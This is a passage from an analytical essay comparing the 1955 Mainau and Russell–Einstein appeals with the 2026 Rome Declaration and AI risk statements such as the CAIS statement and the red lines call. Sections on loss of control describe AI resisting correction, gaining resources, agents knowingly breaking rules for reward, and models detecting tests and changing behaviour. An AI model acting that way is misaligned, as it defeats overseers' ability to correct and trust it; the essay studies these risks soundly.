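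The Rome Declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), does not mention Mainau. It ends with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto's line about remembering one's humanity, in the same final sentence that the Chicago participants had used. The Rome Declaration is therefore connected to the Mainau Declaration through its organisers. The manifesto was probably easier to use, because its signatories had spoken as human beings and many of the guests in Rome were politicians, clergy or campaigners. Even so, the Rome Declaration describes Russell and Einstein as "Nobel Laureates", which makes the manifesto sound more like a laureate declaration than it was.

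They also drew on the authority of Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, had appeared in May. Schmidt explained, in a remark printed in Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026), that he might reach a million people but the Pope could reach 2 billion. In his speech to the assembly, *Humanity…must summon the moral courage to prevail against the danger*, the cardiologist James Muller (2026) recalled that when he and others founded IPPNW with Soviet doctors in 1980, critics called them tools of the communists. He silenced the charge by reading out a letter of support from Pope John Paul II, who was known for his anti-communism. Otto Hahn had worried about the same accusation in 1955 and had dealt with it by leaving communists out.

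The text has six principles. The participants wanted to disarm "the next arms race", in AI as well as nuclear weapons. They asked AI developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to accept liability if the models depart from them. They wanted humans to keep the final decision on any nuclear launch. They called for shared mechanisms, such as verification and outside evaluation, to "enable" a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI development. They asked for education to prepare young people for these threats. They also demanded negotiations on eliminating nuclear weapons within an agreed period, which goes much further than the 2024 declaration.

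The participants' most concrete new demand was for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. "Reckless" is vague. The treaty would presumably cover a system that launches missiles by itself, but it might not cover one that interprets satellite data or recommends targets, and every government would call its own systems careful. Mares reported in *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'* that the participants demanded a ban on AI in nuclear launch systems, which is stricter than what they wrote.

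Employees of AI companies took part in the discussions. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) lists experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *The pope, AI and nuclear war* (Djinis) names Kim Stachenfeld, a scientist at Google DeepMind, and Miles Brundage, who had already left OpenAI. Researchers from DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute gave talks on the first day, according to *Nobel laureates, experts discuss nuclear war and AI at Borgo Laudato Si* (de Carvalho, 2026). Participants worked on the declaration in groups, so these researchers may have influenced the clauses on AI development. But their attendance did not commit their employers to anything, and none of these reports mentions a company endorsing the text.

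The safest figure for how many laureates signed the Rome Declaration on the day is "over a dozen", from a photo caption in *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026). ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026) states that the laureates who were present signed, but counts of attendance differ. Mares writes that more than two dozen laureates attended, while *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* (Taboada and Torres Fonseca, 2026) gives more than 30. The figure of 30 in Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) includes organisations that have won the prize, which may explain part of the difference. Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration* reports that more than 200 academics, innovators and laureates signed, but that looks like the total attendance.

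The organisers later opened the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) for anyone to sign. The version for signature has slightly different wording and no list of names beside it. This is a disadvantage for an appeal that depends on its signatories' prizes, and the organisers in 2024 avoided it by printing all 104 names under the text.

### AI in nuclear command and AI as a danger in itself

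The Rome participants moved between three dangers: AI in nuclear command, an AI arms race, and AI that escapes human control. According to Clarke, the organisers held that the great challenges of the century could no longer be "understood or governed in isolation". The dangers make each other worse, but they work differently, and a measure against one may not reduce the others.

AI in nuclear command could cause a disaster without being especially intelligent. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could do so by reinforcing leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding them with information in a crisis. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, made a similar point about military AI at the assembly, according to IPS's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026). In her view, the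 danger is that people hand over decisions, and growing dependence on automated systems changes military operations even when a human officially has the last word.

If she is right, keeping a human in charge of the final launch decision is not enough. A president who has six minutes to decide and sees only what an AI system has selected has little more than formal control. The demands in Rome for longer decision times and lower alert levels would help more with this problem than the rule on who gives the order, and they would have made sense before AI.

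Muller went further, telling the assembly that nobody could stop AI software from being integrated into nuclear weapon systems and that the only solution was to abolish the weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the treaty demand, because a treaty against reckless integration is pointless if integration can't be stopped. He may be too pessimistic, since a treaty could forbid the worst uses without stopping all of them. But he has a point about verification, because software is easy to hide and quick to change, unlike the missiles and bombers that inspectors can count.

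An AI arms race would be a problem even if no army connected AI to a nuclear weapon. States or companies that fear falling behind have a reason to skip safety work. The Rome participants also expected AI to sharpen economic rivalry between nuclear powers and make cyberattacks easier. Romano Prodi, a former president of the European Commission, told the assembly that rivalry between the United States and China was making real international regulation much harder. The comparison with the nuclear arms race is useful only up to a point, because the participants also wanted AI for medicine and science. They could not ask for its elimination as they did for nuclear weapons, so "disarming" AI has to mean something closer to regulating it.

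AI that escapes human control would be dangerous even in a world without nuclear weapons. The participants addressed this danger most directly in a clause on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. They wrote that no organisation should start this process in fully automated form, and no government should allow it, without the means to monitor the systems and halt them if necessary. A company that believed it had an adequate off switch could therefore go ahead, and the participants did not say who would judge whether the switch worked.

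This third danger received less argument in the declaration than the other two, although it had its own session on the first day. IPS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2026) described it as the issue that had brought the participants together, and opened with HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Most of the declaration's opening section on AI concerns nuclear crises, jobs, cyberattacks, false information and the concentration of power. The 1955 declaration helps little with the missing argument, because it concerned weapons that people might decide to use, and the laureates did not have to consider whether the weapons might act on their own.

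On 29 July, less than two weeks after the signing, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders published "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal about this danger. Speaking as people who worked in the field rather than as Nobel laureates, they warned that they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control.

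## Whether the 1955 model fits expert warnings about AI

"Pacing the Frontier" is an expert warning, a public appeal that carries authority because its signatories work in the field that creates the danger. The best-known expert warning about AI is the one-sentence CAIS statement, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

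### The CAIS statement and three later appeals

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), wanted a text that experts could sign even if they disagreed about the exact risks and remedies. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, quotes him saying that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message". The preamble to the CAIS *Statement on AI Risk* adds that people found it hard to voice concern about the worst dangers, and that a list of well-known names would let them see how many others shared it. The Mainau organisers also kept their text general, but they still drew the radical conclusion that nations must give up force, while the CAIS signatories asked only for attention.

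More than 350 people signed at first, including the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, a retired professor, and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. Hinton and Hassabis became Nobel laureates after signing, when they won 2024 prizes in physics and chemistry respectively.

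The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions neither Mainau nor the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. It quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and Hendrycks, who wanted the conversations that nuclear scientists were having "before the creation of the atomic bomb". Those conversations took place at least ten years before the Mainau Declaration. No known appeal devoted mainly to AI invokes Mainau, and the Rome Declaration invoked Russell and Einstein. The AI warnings therefore resemble the Mainau Declaration without any known link to it.

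Three later appeals went further than the CAIS statement. In September 2025 two research organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. They asked governments to agree on things that AI systems must never do or be used for. They gave the example of a ban on systems that copy themselves without human permission, but left the final list to scientists and diplomats. As precedents they cited treaties, including those on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and two expert statements on AI, from 2018 and 2024. They did not cite either of the 1955 appeals.

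The statement on superintelligence followed in October 2025. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the signatories opposed developing AI that could outthink humans at nearly every cognitive task, at least until it was safe and had "strong public buy-in". In the same article, the AI researcher Stuart Russell said the statement demanded adequate safety measures first and was not a ban in the usual sense. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* lists Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories.

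*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, has a similarly wide range of supporters, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Bertrand Russell hoped for the same effect in 1955, when he looked for signatories who disagreed about politics.

| Appeal | Main demand | Signatories | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
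| CAIS statement, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority | More than 350 at first, including three company heads | No specific demand to meet |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | An enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 | More than 300, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or Turing Awards | No agreement |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it | More than 2,000 within days | No international prohibition |
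| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Keep humans in charge of AI | More than 40 organisations, as well as individuals | No known law or treaty based on it |

Governments will almost certainly miss the red lines deadline of the end of 2026. The organisers had suggested that a group of willing states could at least open treaty negotiations by then. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Three days later AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which both organisers of the red lines call supported, put the number of leaders at more than 27. It also urged governments to open negotiations "now", so they evidently had not yet done so. On 23 November the UN secretary-general,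 António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That year would end almost eleven months after the red lines deadline.

### What the signatories know

The case for following the 1955 model depends on four premises: that the signatories understand the danger, that they are disinterested, that the danger is real, and that a warning can change what people do.

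The CAIS signatories satisfy the first premise better than the Mainau laureates did. Hinton and Bengio helped to invent the methods behind current AI systems, while Gerhard Domagk's work on antibacterial drugs gave him no expertise in fallout. The red lines call combines both kinds of authority. Among its Nobel laureates, Hinton and John Hopfield won for work on neural networks, but Joseph Stiglitz is an economist and Jennifer Doudna won for a gene-editing method.

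But AI experts disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then leading AI research at Meta, did not sign the CAIS statement. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that Hinton and LeCun disagree so much that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. In 1955 scientists argued about how much harm fallout would do, but none of them doubted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city.

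The disagreement doesn't make the signatories a fringe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. Forty per cent of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. The other 60 per cent thought it less likely, and a system could seek power without causing extinction.

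In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that such a dispute is not symmetrical, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and a precaution that costs *C* would remove a fraction *e* of the risk. On average, the precaution is worth taking if *peL* > *C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C*/(*eL*). When *L* is the death of everyone, this threshold is very low. Sceptics then have to show that the probability is below it, which is much harder than showing that disaster is unlikely.

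Price compares the dispute with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated the real risk at about 1 in 100. He suggests a stricter standard for a danger to the whole species than for commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights.

One problem with the principle is that a large enough *L* would justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined danger. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. They are, but they come from the experts whose reliability is in question. His principle is a good reason to investigate the risk but a much weaker guide to what to do about it, because a treaty that nobody obeys has an *e* near zero and a ban on useful AI could have a very large *C*. The CAIS signatories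 proposed no precaution, so nobody can apply the principle to their statement.

Expertise in AI also covers only part of the question. Someone who knows how to train a model doesn't necessarily know whether companies will cut corners or governments will cooperate. Similarly, the work of the physicists of 1955 gave them no special insight into whether fear would keep the peace. AI experts could reduce the problem by vouching for a detailed assessment, as the climate laureates did in 2015. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, would be an obvious choice.

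### What the signatories stand to gain

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were warning about a technology their own companies were racing to build. Strict rules could burden smaller competitors, and a warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power. Altman supported government licences for the makers of the largest models. Yet he had threatened to leave Europe over its planned AI rules, then partly backed down, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). He seems to have favoured regulation in general more than a particular law that would bind OpenAI.

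This objection applies to only some of the signatories. Most were academics, and Hinton had left Google that month so he could speak freely. Swoboda and colleagues add that companies usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy firms did. Meta's leaders, who had commercial interests similar to those of the three company heads, did not sign. Academics have interests of their own, though, and a professor can sign a sentence about extinction without changing their research.

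The signatories of 1955 also had interests of their own. Some of the Germans wanted to resume work on reactors and had reputations to repair because of their wartime records. But none of the signatories was selling hydrogen bombs. A closer parallel to the CAIS statement, which leaders of AI companies signed, would be a Mainau Declaration signed by the directors of the American and Soviet weapons laboratories, who then continued their weapons work.

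The Göttingen scientists answered doubts about their sincerity by refusing to work on nuclear weapons. The CAIS signatories made no such promise. The company heads among them could answer that a firm that stops alone will only let a less careful rival get ahead. This argument suits them, but it has some force. Rendall and colleagues, who have no AI company to defend, also think that those most willing to ignore safety may reach superintelligence first. That risk is a reason for an agreement that binds every company, which the CAIS signatories did not ask for. Readers have good reason to discount the company heads' signatures, but much less reason to discount Hinton's or Bengio's.

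### A forecast instead of a weapon

By 1955 the atomic bomb had destroyed two cities, whereas human extinction through AI is a forecast. The CAIS signatories did not explain how it would happen. A professor of AI who knew many of them complained about this omission in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*. He thought their wording was bound to cause alarm and that they should have been more specific.

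Other writers have explained how AI could cause the harm that experts warn about. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two main routes. In one, people use AI to make weapons, especially biological or chemical ones. Researchers showed in 2022 that they could easily get an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons instead.

The other route is loss of control, and the argument for it has several steps. It is hard to specify exactly what an AI system should do. Whatever the system's goal is, staying switched on and gaining resources will help it reach that goal. AI that can improve AI might quickly become far more capable than people. If its goals were wrong, it would have both a reason to resist correction and the ability to do so. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them.

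The Mainau Declaration was also partly a forecast. Nobody had seen a war with hydrogen bombs, and Russell admitted that no expert thought the worst results certain. But the 1955 signatories only had to assume that governments would use weapons they already had, whereas the argument about losing control of AI concerns systems that don't exist yet.

Some critics think people would have plenty of chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent doomsday computer is simply not to build one, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the machines off. Swoboda and colleagues agree that humanity could stop before building superintelligence, but they doubt it could intervene afterwards, since the system would be better than people at planning and persuasion. If they are right,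 the timing of the Mainau Declaration is a poor model. The laureates issued it ten years after Hiroshima, when there was still time to act, but a warning about superintelligence might have to succeed before any comparable event.

The incidents disclosed in 2026 provide some of the missing evidence, because people have now observed one step of the argument that they had only predicted before. Rendall and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI and by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on a hacking incident involving AI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They also cite an incident report by the British government's AI Security Institute. They conclude that AI systems already break rules knowingly in pursuit of a reward.

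The incidents don't show that an AI system could outwit everyone who tried to stop it, or that its goals would lead it to kill people. They are more like the Bikini test of 1954 than like Hiroshima. The fallout that harmed Japanese fishermen proved that a hydrogen bomb could poison people far from the explosion, but not that a nuclear war would poison everyone. The absence of worse incidents isn't very reassuring either, because advanced models can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour.

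### What the warnings have changed

As with the appeals of 1955 and 1957, there is little evidence that the CAIS statement changed policy. Its organisers mainly wanted to make extinction risk a respectable subject. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, one signatory later described the statement's impact as "ongoing, large, and positive" and mentioned showing it to officials and business leaders, but this is a participant's impression without any measurement.

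Polls from 2023 show that the public was worried. The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) press release cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought that AI threatened humanity's future. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) cites YouGov polling in Britain and the United States, in which 83 per cent believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and 78 per cent supported a "global watchdog". But the poll in the press release was already out when the CAIS statement appeared, and Miotti works for Control AI, one of the campaign groups behind the YouGov polling. None of these polls compared people who had read the statement with people who hadn't.

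In three online experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read about catastrophic risks, some about present harms and some about benefits. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about them, although participants remained much more worried about present harms. The experiments are good evidence that warnings can affect opinion in the short term, but they don't show how long the effect lasts or whether famous signatories make it stronger.

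Governments have used the CAIS statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her State of the Union address in September 2023. Price notes that the White House and Downing Street also discussed extinction risk before the first international AI safety summit, which Britain held that November. The statement may have helped put the subject on the agenda. But Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden before it came out, and ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue, so governments would probably have taken an interest anyway.

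The statement is only one sentence long, which has made it easy to cite for different purposes. Miotti used it to support a worldwide limit on the computing power developers may use to train a model. Rendall and colleagues used it to argue against an AI race between the United States and China. Neither position follows from the statement, and some signatories would presumably reject both.

By late 2026 politicians were asking for more. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines in September (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). In November governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in Paris to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, 2026). The summer's incidents probably did more to bring this about than any appeal. The leaders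 who signed the call of 21 September referred near its beginning to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Earlier warnings may still have helped them see why such incidents mattered.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. They argued that such talk helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has also called doomsday talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. These critics wanted more attention for problems such as biased decisions, false information and loss of privacy.

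Swoboda and colleagues examined the argument one claim at a time and found little support for it. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings about extinction do. Politicians have not neglected present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches and funding, stayed steady or grew while extinction risk was in the news.

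Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so he is not a neutral judge. But Hoes and Gilardi tested the objection directly in experiments and reached a similar conclusion. People who read about catastrophic risks did not become less concerned about present harms.

Money and legislators' time are limited, however, even if concern is not. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may do little to prevent a loss of control. Other measures would help with both problems, such as an independent body with the power to inspect AI models for discrimination and dangerous capabilities.
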